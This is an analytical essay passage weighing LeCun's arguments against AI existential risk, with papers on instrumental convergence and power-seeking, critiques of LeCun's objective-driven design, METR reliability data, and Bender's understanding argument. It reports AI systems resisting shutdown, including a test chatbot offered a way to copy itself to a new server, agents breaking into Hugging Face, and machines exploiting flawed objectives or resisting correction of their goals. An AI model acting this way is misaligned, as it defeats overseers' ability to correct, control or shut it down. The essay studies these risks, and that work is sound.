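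LeCun's replies therefore fit the second reading much better. But someone who had read only his article with Zador would have had good reason to adopt the first and think that they had missed the point. "Why would a sentient AI want to take over the world? It wouldn't," they wrote, and they never mentioned that a goal can produce subgoals. They also reasoned that AI has no survival instinct because it didn't evolve, which doesn't follow, since evolution could be one source of self-preservation among several.

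LeCun also confused his own reply by claiming later in the thread that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior" than hardwired ones, since otherwise animals like orangutans would seek dominance. If true, this would make even a badly designed machine fairly safe. But in the coffee model, survival is worth as much to the robot as the coffee it would otherwise lose, and a hardwired drive could change that calculation only by changing the rewards. The orangutan example doesn't support him either, because an animal that lives alone gains little by ruling others, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict that it will try. Dominance does benefit male elephants, which, according to the article itself, fight because only the strongest get to mate.

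One forum writer who found LeCun frustrating still offered a kinder explanation of the article, suggesting that many ordinary readers really do imagine AI with human urges and that LeCun may think it more important to correct them than to answer specialists. That would be a legitimate purpose if the article had stopped there, but Zador and LeCun went on to conclude that the robots will remain under our command "even in the worst case". To support that conclusion, they needed to answer the better argument, and the answer appeared only in the comments.

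### What they disagreed about

LeCun's considered position, put together from those comments, looks like this:

1. A powerful machine with a bad objective and no safeguards would be dangerous.
2. Designers will build in safeguards.
3. When the safeguards turn out to have gaps, people will correct the objective.
4. If that fails, people or other machines will stop the machine.
5. So there is no high risk of building an existential threat by accident.

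This argument is better than the one about elephants. Anyone who makes it also concedes much more to the other side, because the outcome then depends on how people behave.

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, supported premise 2 by asking why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. Russell answered that people do it "all the time". The standard method in AI is to give a system a fixed objective and improve its ability to achieve it. Richard Mallah added that there are too many caveats to list in an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

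The best evidence in the thread was about Facebook, LeCun's employer at the time. LeCun mentioned that it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because side effects had appeared and the company had taken measures. Both were partly right, since Facebook's history counts against premise 2 and supports premise 3.

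LeCun says the robot will let you turn it off after it delivers the coffee. This holds for a single cup, but few useful jobs have such a clear end. Suppose the robot has 10,000 coffees left to deliver, and a shutdown would stop it from delivering any of them. A 1% risk of shutdown then means an expected loss of 100 coffees, so a penalty of 10 for resisting shutdown no longer deters it. Designers would have to set a penalty large enough to outweigh everything the robot might ever gain, or limit what it can gain. LeCun could reply that this is ordinary engineering, and that his second answer already ruled out open-ended objectives.

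Premise 4 deserved more attention than it got. LeCun asserted without argument that a specialized defender always wins. Bengio pointed out that when one AI system judges another, the judge tends to be biased, and that a system trained against a fixed judge learns to exploit it. The defender's designers would also have to give it a good objective, which is the problem the defender was supposed to solve.

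By the end, LeCun had listed what he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to update it, should do so when bad effects emerge, and need to be able to train the machine easily through interaction, much as parents teach children. He then identified the crux more clearly than most skeptics have, writing that "perhaps where we disagree" is the risk of accidentally building a system that has a bad objective, is impossible to modify, and is powerful enough to threaten everyone.

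Bengio replied that small mistakes stay small only while the agents making them are weak. As agents become more capable, he argued, they get better at exploiting flaws in their objectives, the damage grows, and people have less time to react. The preserved thread ends with this comment, so it doesn't include any reply LeCun may have made.

### How Bengio restated both sides

Halfway through, Bengio summarized the argument turn by turn. In his summary, LeCun and Zador say it would be stupid to build dominance instincts into AI. Russell replies that imperfect objectives can produce dangerous behavior without such instincts. LeCun and Zador say designers would add rules to protect people. Russell doubts that the rules would ever be complete, and thinks a powerful system could exploit any gaps, as corporations do when they act legally but immorally. LeCun and Zador then propose defensive robots.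 Bengio noted that Russell hadn't answered this directly, and said he was inferring Russell's view from a sarcastic remark about the National Rifle Association.

Dennett's first rule is to restate a position in a way its holder approves of, and Bengio's summary came close. Zador agreed with much of it. LeCun made two corrections. He said that people have for millennia designed objectives, in the form of laws, for entities more powerful than individuals, and that his defensive machines would be like police with authority only over other AI systems, not like soldiers. Neither correction invalidated the summary. Bengio had used terms that both sides accepted, and he marked his guess as a guess, so Russell could easily have corrected it.

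His suggestion that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, was more speculative, since neither LeCun nor Zador had given a number. It was still useful because it turned a quarrel about stupidity into a question about how much risk is acceptable. If the remaining 0.1% means extinction, two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to worry.

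Alexander Turner, who was then a student trying to prove that instrumental convergence is real, later reviewed the debate and thought it confused. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but credited the article with one good point: people choose the objective, so why must it reward seeking power? He thought the two sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is an AI system's best strategy, or that the system will learn to seek power, given the environment it will face and what we believe about the objectives it may have.

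### Turner's theorems and Thorstad's reply

In 2021 Turner and several colleagues published theorems that go some way toward an answer. They imagined an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with later rewards counting for less, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because power concerns the future. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, so power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

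Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If four different rewards are shuffled among the four states in every possible way, the highest reward falls on shutdown in a quarter of the shuffles. In the other three quarters, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and his colleagues proved more generally that, whatever rewards you start with, at least as many shuffles favor the part of the environment with more options as favor the part with fewer.

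Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this falls well short of what the risk argument needs. He separates three claims:

- *Goal realization*: power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: many agents would therefore seek power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: many agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

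Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law, which the coffee model represents as a large *c*. Turner and his colleagues show that keeping options open is often useful, but they only conjecture that agents will therefore gather resources at everyone else's expense.

Thorstad also shows how much the theorems depend on counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the rest of the environment has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 shuffles out of 13. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. A defender could say that a clever agent would see that all ten states are much the same.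 But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, which the original argument relied on.

Thorstad's third objection is that shuffled rewards may have nothing to do with how an agent gets its goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would become a criminal, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one. Similarly, a system trained by people who want it to be helpful doesn't get its goals by having its rewards shuffled. In his earlier paper on the same theorems, Thorstad called this problem "designer neutrality". If the theorems assume nothing about the designers, they show at most that designers need to use *some* judgment. Showing that judgment won't be enough takes a separate argument.

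Thorstad's argument is close to LeCun's complaint about moronic objectives, but it is politer and his claim is more modest. LeCun says designers will get the objective right or nearly right, whereas Thorstad says only that the theorems give no reason to think they won't.

Thorstad offers some evidence that modern systems understand more than the coffee robot does. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused for the right moral reasons. The refusal counts against the idea that designers must write down every harm in advance, but it is weak evidence about behavior. Any current chatbot can explain why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

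### What an agent with random goals would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from an assumption more generous to the risk argument. He assumes that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. She is equally likely to prefer either of two options, but when there are three or more, some become more likely choices than others, and Gallow finds three kinds of bias.

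Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, and she often prefers to keep her current desires. She also tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a 1 in 10 chance of being her favorite, so nine times out of ten she waits.

Gallow shows that Sia's bias toward having more choices, which may look like a taste for power, isn't even a taste for survival. It can lead her to play a round of Russian roulette rather than take a safe option that ends the game, because she gets the same choice again if she lives. He finds no general bias toward gathering resources, improving her own intelligence or staying alive. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000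 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Gallow's results support LeCun's position only in part. Russell had said that *any goal whatsoever* gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. Gallow points out that a machine sent to fetch milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, and that one whose only goal is to destroy itself has no reason to survive. But the bias toward keeping one's desires threatens LeCun's plan to correct bad objectives as problems appear. Gallow notes that Sia may not let people shut her down to change what she wants. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

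Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against both Gallow and Thorstad. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often doesn't predict much, because options can't always be ranked by power until you know what the agent wants. For example, a fortune gives more power for some purposes and an army for others. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

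If Tarsney is right, harmless behavior in weak systems is only limited evidence about very strong ones, because the pull toward power becomes easier to predict as total control comes within reach. LeCun would have to rely on safeguards and correction working before then. But Tarsney isn't sure that alignment will be hard, and philosophers who take extinction seriously don't treat the matter as settled either. Cappelen and colleagues grant that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as most states compete without trying to wipe each other out.

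None of these papers is a reconstruction of LeCun. They give related doubts a precise form, and he might reject some of the premises.

### A machine with fixed drives

In the 2019 thread, LeCun also made a point that got little attention. He said existing AI systems were trained in advance to optimize an objective and then did their tasks without using it, so they had no way to invent a dangerous new strategy for achieving it. Turner has since moved toward a similar view. He now thinks it misleading to treat a reward as the goal of the system it trains, because rewards shape a system's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal.

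However, this defense doesn't apply to LeCun's own design. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches the kind of system he hopes will replace language models. The system has a "world model" that predicts what will happen and an "actor" that searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest "cost". Minimizing this cost is the system's objective whenever it plans, much like Russell's robot.

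The design's safety depends heavily on its "intrinsic cost" module, which serves as the machine's basic drives and measures its discomfort as a single number. LeCun suggests the number might go up when the robot's battery runs low or when it sees a person in pain, and down when it explores something new or gets praise from people. The module is hard-wired, and he says neither learning nor outside interference must be able to change it, or the machine might drift toward bad behavior. A separate "critic", which does learn, predicts future discomfort, and a "configurator" can adjust the drives for different tasks.

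Vendrov read the design sympathetically in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022). Because the machine plans explicitly, people might be able to read its plans and check them for disasters before it acts. Safety work would resemble that on self-driving cars, where engineers understand each part but have to keep testing for surprises in how the parts interact. Vendrov presents these as implications of the design, but some of them improve on it, since LeCun left the safety guardrails largely unspecified.

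Vendrov's conclusions are less comforting than the comparison with cars suggests. If a machine's behavior comes from interactions that nobody can predict, whether it causes a disaster depends mostly on how carefully people use it. Careful use gets expensive. A rule of thumb in computing is that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability costs ten times as much. Vendrov thinks getting everyone to pay would take "a very high level of coordination". LeCun's premise about competent designers would then have to hold for every company that builds such machines.

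In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) quotes everything specific that LeCun wrote about the intrinsic cost, then points out that three of the suggested drives lead to instrumental convergence. A machine that dislikes running out of power has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. One that dislikes pain has a reason to control anyone who might hurt it, and one that craves novelty has a reason to stop people from boring it. Byrnes argues that removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and useful goals like designing a better solar cell cause the same problem.

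LeCun also proposed kinder drives, such as enjoying human company and disliking human pain. He described them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people watch video recorded by the robot and score each frame for whether a human is nearby, happy, in pain, or praising the robot. A neural network learns to imitate the scores, and the designers then freeze it inside the cost module.

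Byrnes then imagines the machine strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin. They are always nearby, never in pain, blissful and grateful, so the machine gets nearly perfect scores. He gives this only as an example of how a machine able to change the world can create situations unlike anything in its training, where neither the frozen scores nor the critic's predictions are reliable. Because the machine searches for plans with good predicted scores, it also tends to find cases where its own judgment is wrong. Russell's objection to lists of penalties also applies to learned scores.

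LeCun's project could still succeed even if Byrnes's critique is right. Byrnes believes a solution probably exists, since human brains have drives that make most people reasonably kind, and he spends most of his working days looking for it. He also anticipates the defense that a sketch of a whole research program can't explain every part, and replies that anyone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species would first have to settle whether it would care about people.

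Byrnes's reconstruction is a good example of how to treat an incomplete argument. He quotes LeCun, labels his own additions as guesses, and invites LeCun to say what he had in mind. Someone could still object that the video-scoring scheme is cruder than anything LeCun would build, but LeCun would then need to describe the better scheme.

The 2022 design also conflicts with what LeCun said in the 2019 thread. There, safety depended on people being able to add new terms to the objective after something went wrong, but the deepest part of the 2022 design's objective can't change. The conflict goes away if the configurator and the critic can make all the necessary corrections, or if people can safely retire a faulty machine and build a new one. The second option again depends on whether the faulty machine would let them.

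One forum commenter complained that people worried about AI had been less charitable to LeCun than they could be. The commenter wrote that LeCun's arguments may be cursory, but he won a Turing Award and has a rough plan for building AI that includes a rough plan for safety. The complaint is fair against anyone who still says that LeCun doesn't understand instrumental convergence. The award is a good reason to look for a serious idea behind a flippant remark, but it can't settle who is right, because Hinton and Bengio shared it and disagree with him about AI risk. A charitable reading also can't supply the missing contents of the cost module, which were still missing after Byrnes tried to fill them in.

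### The argument in 2026

LeCun's conclusion hasn't changed. In a February interview that Digital Watch published as *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he said that AI will eventually surpass people in every domain, though perhaps not in his lifetime. He expects each of us to manage a staff of intelligent machines that "do our bidding", as politicians and professors already manage people smarter than themselves. The comparison shows that the smartest person in an organization doesn't automatically run it. But human staff need their salaries, answer to the law, and can't copy themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence about machines without those limits. According to 박, he also said in Seoul in October that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers.

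Other skeptics have repaired his argument by removing the appeal to evolution. An article from Human Progress says that *properly designed* AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, and so need not develop ambitions of their own. This version avoids the bad inference in the 2019 article, but it depends entirely on the systems being properly designed.

Researchers have tested whether language models try to avoid being shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines one such test. The researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that it would be shut down because the company had lost interest in that goal, and explaining how it might copy itself to a new server. Hinton concluded from the story that such systems "want to survive like we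 do". When the journalist asked him about it, he gave the general argument about intelligent agents that can create subgoals.

In the coffee model, telling a system that nothing else matters sets *c* to 0. A chatbot that tries to save itself under those instructions behaves as Russell predicted, but LeCun had already conceded that case. The test can't show how often systems in ordinary use resist shutdown, or whether they would without such strong hints.

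Evidence of this kind does count against the claim that AI systems have only the goals people give them. Language models learn from text written by humans, who did evolve, and that text contains many people and fictional robots trying not to die. A model might pick up something like a survival drive by imitation, without natural selection or reasoning about subgoals. Neither side had considered this possibility in the Facebook thread. The forum writer who had defended LeCun's choice of audience noted in 2026 that the naive picture of humanlike AI had turned out more accurate than people expected, though he thought the effect would fade as other kinds of training became more important.

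The summer's break-ins give more reason to doubt the premise that designers will be competent. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. In the same week, an OpenAI safety researcher named that weakness as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. LeCun treats it as a reason not to worry, because better engineering would have prevented the incidents. But in 2019 he dismissed the coffee robot scenario, arguing that nobody clever enough to build a super-intelligent machine would be careless enough to leave out the safeguards. If he is right about the labs, the companies building the strongest systems already are that careless, and his case depends on people noticing and correcting their mistakes in time. They have done so thus far, but the agents involved were bad at hiding what they did.

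## LeCun's argument that errors compound in language models

LeCun's best-known argument against language models contains a formula, so it is easy to see exactly what a repair changes. Language models are *autoregressive*, which means that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun gave the argument in talks from 2023 onward, and published notes on his MIT keynote that July, *Objective-Driven AI*, contain the formula. The fullest statement is on the slides of a Harvard lecture with the same title, LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Picture all possible answers as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has probability *e* of leaving the smaller tree, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

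P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time. At 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words, the figure is 0.7%. LeCun concludes on his slide that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and never corrected. LeCun has acknowledged that he assumes independence. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was a strong assumption. MCnad, who thinks this assumption is where the argument goes wrong, reports in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?* that LeCun said "assuming independence of errors" when he presented the argument at the AI Action Summit. The Harvard slide omits this qualification, so people who saw only the slide could reasonably think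 he had overlooked it. LeCun was still calling autoregressive language models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

### What long correct answers refute

The quick objection that chatbots write long, correct answers refutes an error rate of 1%, but not the argument itself. A model that gets 1,000-token answers right half the time must have an average *e* of about 0.07%. The slide gives no value for *e*, and with a small enough value the formula allows correct essays and still predicts failure at the length of a book. The objection does expose a gap in the argument, because without a value for *e*, "doomed" could mean failing after a paragraph or after a library's worth of text.

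It is less clear that self-correction refutes the formula. Suppose a model makes a slip, notices it and ends with the right answer. If that counts as a correct answer, the slip never left the tree of correct answers, and *e* covers only the mistakes a model can't recover from. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, reads *e* this way and accepts the algebra, but asks whether the formula describes real systems, especially those paired with a program that checks their output.

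The argument also works without assuming that errors are independent. Let *e*ᵢ be the chance of a fatal error at token *i*, given that there hasn't been one yet. The chance of success is the product of all the (1 − *e*ᵢ), even if errors are linked, and it still falls exponentially as long as *e*ᵢ stays above some fixed positive minimum. With a constant 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of success at 500 tokens is 0.7%. But if the chance of a fatal error is 1% at the first token, half of that at the second, a third at the third, and so on, the chance of success is 93%. The argument therefore depends on how large the chance of a fatal error is and how it changes along the way, and we can't determine either by algebra.

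There are reasons to expect the error rate *e* to vary. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small fraction of tokens, the "key tokens," hold a text together, and cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. If only one token in ten could ruin an answer, a 500-token answer would have 50 chances to go wrong, and with *e* at 1% it would succeed 61% of the time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes *exposure bias*, an effect in the other direction, in which a model that has made a mistake bases everything that follows on a faulty text.

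### A repaired version

Tokens are a poor unit for this argument, because many of them hardly matter. The steps of a task are a better one. The argument also improves if it lets the system catch a share *c* of its own mistakes:

1. A long task succeeds only if every step ends up right.
2. At each step, the system makes a mistake with probability *e* and catches a share *c* of its mistakes in time.
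3. The rate of uncaught mistakes, *e*(1 − *c*), stays about the same however long the task is.
4. So the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*, which falls exponentially as tasks get longer.

If *e* is 1% and the system catches 90% of its mistakes, the rate of uncaught mistakes is 0.1% per step. The chance of success over 500 steps then rises from 0.7% to 61%.

| Uncaught mistakes per step | Success at 100 steps | Success at 500 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
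|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 6,931 steps |

The last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the uncaught rate, so dividing that rate by ten makes the manageable task ten times longer.

This is a steelman, and saying that LeCun meant it all along would be an iron man. He was talking about tokens and wanted to show that the whole approach was a dead end. He granted that training could make *e* smaller, so it would also be unfair to say that he thought the limit could never move. He claimed that the problem would remain until somebody built a fluent system that wasn't autoregressive.

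After this repair, the argument no longer singles out language models, because premises 1 to 3 could describe any worker, including a person. They could also describe the design LeCun prefers, which plans by applying the same world model to one time step after another, so errors in its predictions can build up too. He could answer that his machine would look at the results of each action and plan again, but an agent built on a language model can also do that.

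### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This corresponds to the last column of the table, but measured in human time instead of steps.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's early results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks completes a quarter of its two-day tasks. The model also implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude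 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks contain many steps, that failing any of them is fatal, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

People did better than they would have with a constant failure rate. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

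Ord changed his mind about the agents in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data:

success at length *t* = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

Here *T* is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 0.1% of the time, while one with a *k* of 0.6 would succeed 6% of the time.

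That seems to weaken premise 3, but the same curve predicts lower reliability on short tasks than a constant rate does. With a constant rate, an agent is 99% reliable on tasks up to 1/69 as long as its horizon. With *k* at 0.6, the fraction is about 1/1,200. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the limit falls from about ten minutes to under 40 seconds. Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain", since METR's own curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's does.

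Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from either curve how the risk changes *during* a task. Because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete tend to be easy for their length, the failure rate can seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. The rate might be rising, or human time might be a loose measure of difficulty. In METR's newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

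Premise 3 is therefore unproven. The repeated runs also suggest that many failures aren't random slips. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random, it would sometimes succeed on nearly every task. A model that fails the same task every time more likely can't do some part of it. Longer tasks may contain more parts that the model can't do, which would make success rates fall with length for a reason that has little to do with compounding.

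### How far the limit has moved

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested compounding more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named a word at each turn, and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in that test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

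The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, and larger models had this weakness too. LeCun's formula overestimated these models' accuracy because it assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely.

"Thinking" models, which learn through trial and reward to reason before answering, didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four without reasoning first, whereas GPT-5 did 2,176. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one uncaught mistake per 10,000 steps.

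LeCun's Harvard slides recommend abandoning generative models altogether, but these models improved while still writing one token at a time. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from producing the most likely continuation of the text so far toward completing the task successfully. Adding numbers is a narrow test, and Sinha and colleagues say doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

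METR's broader measurements have moved in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's methods paper, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which in the repaired argument means a lower *e* and a higher *c*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour in early 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If each model's failure rate is constant throughout a task,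 going from one hour to 40 means that failures per human-minute fell from about 1.2% to 0.03% in under two years.

The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Real work is also harder than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

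In mathematics, a system can catch nearly every mistake, which stops small errors from accumulating. In 2026, AI systems wrote long proofs that a computer could check line by line. Suppose a model gets 1% of the steps wrong and a checker rejects each bad step immediately. A proof of 10,000 steps then takes about 10,100 attempted steps. Without correction, the chance of getting all 10,000 steps right would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The checker still can't detect whether the proof is heading anywhere useful or whether somebody stated the wrong theorem.

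Most work has no such checker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models may have had poor ideas from the start, so this doesn't show that errors compounded. But a model can't correct a poor idea it doesn't recognize, so the formula is probably still a better guide to research strategy than to mathematics.

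### What the repair did for LeCun

The repaired argument correctly concludes that reliability limits the length of the tasks a system can complete, and that high reliability on long tasks is very hard to achieve. People who dismiss the original argument because chatbots write good essays miss this. But the repaired argument doesn't support LeCun's conclusion that language models are a dead end. It shows that their prospects depend on two numbers, both of which have improved enormously without the redesign he thought necessary. The repair therefore makes the error in his conclusion easier to see. His other objections to language models, such as their poor grasp of the physical world, don't depend on the formula.

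People who worry about AI risk can make the same mistake. Someone might argue that if AI has a 1% chance of escaping human control each year, humanity has only a 37% chance of getting through a century. This is LeCun's calculation with years in place of tokens. A skeptic would answer that people learn from near misses, so the yearly risk needn't stay at 1%. Anyone who objects to assuming a constant rate in one of these arguments shouldn't take it for granted in the other.

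Even the original argument has limited bearing on existential risk. It concerns step 1 of the risk argument, that people will build systems better than humans at planning and science, and it applies to only one way of building them. LeCun expects other designs to surpass people eventually, so if he is right about language models, the danger might only come later and from a different kind of machine.

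In one respect, LeCun's argument supports concern about AI risk. On the slide where he calls language models doomed, he also calls them "not controllable". If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unacceptable at each action, and nobody catches it, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 actions is 39%. That is a reason to worry about such agents if they turn out to be capable despite their errors, as they have in hacking.

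Skeptics can use the formula too, because taking over from humanity would be a very long task. No checker could confirm in advance that each step would work, and one blunder might expose the whole plan. This supports the premise in the off-switch steelman that early attempts will fail and people will notice. But the support weakens each time the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles.

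## Bender's argument that language models do not understand

LeCun's formula concerns how often language models go wrong. Emily Bender's objection would stand even if they never did, because she denies that a model understands the answers it gets right. The objection is famous under the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability), which people now use for three different claims:

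- *The meaning claim*: a system that learns only from the form of text can't learn what the text means. Bender argued for this in 2020 with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist.
- *The cost claim*: ever larger language models do social and environmental damage. This is the main subject of the 2021 paper that coined the phrase, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.
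- *The hype claim*: talk of extinction is exaggeration that serves the companies building AI. Bender makes this claim in *The AI Con* (2025), her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and in their podcast and newsletter.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a model might understand every word and still use too much electricity. The claim about harms covers energy use, prejudice in text collected from the web, datasets too large for anyone to document, and readers who mistake fluent output for meaningful speech. None of these harms contradicts a step of the risk argument, but the claim about meaning might, because it is about what the models can do.

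### Meaning as a link to something outside language

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* ("NLU" is natural language understanding), define their terms carefully. *Form* is whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

*E* is the set of expressions, and *I* is the set of *communicative intents*, or what people are trying to convey or get done when they speak. *M* contains every pair of an expression and an intent that it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. For example, "Open the window!" goes with the wish that somebody open a window, which is an object outside language. Intents can also be about abstract things, such as a bank account or a computer's file system.

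Listeners work out what a speaker means by combining an expression's *conventional meaning*, which is whatever it contributes in every context, with what they know about the situation. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon for the camera", you have to infer that he wants your hand inside your coat.

The argument then goes like this:

1. A language model learns only by predicting text, so form is all it has to learn from.
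2. Meaning connects form to things outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover that connection.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

Premise 1 is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems that learn in this way. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which they support with a story about an octopus.

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself. While they exchange pleasantries, A may notice nothing. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't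 know what a coconut is, so he sends something B used to say in similar conversations, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to tell her. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller prompted it with the same emergency.

They also give the example of a model trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but not on what any of the programs do when they run. They say that asking this model for a program's output would be unfair, which is their point, because its training data leave out exactly the information it needs.

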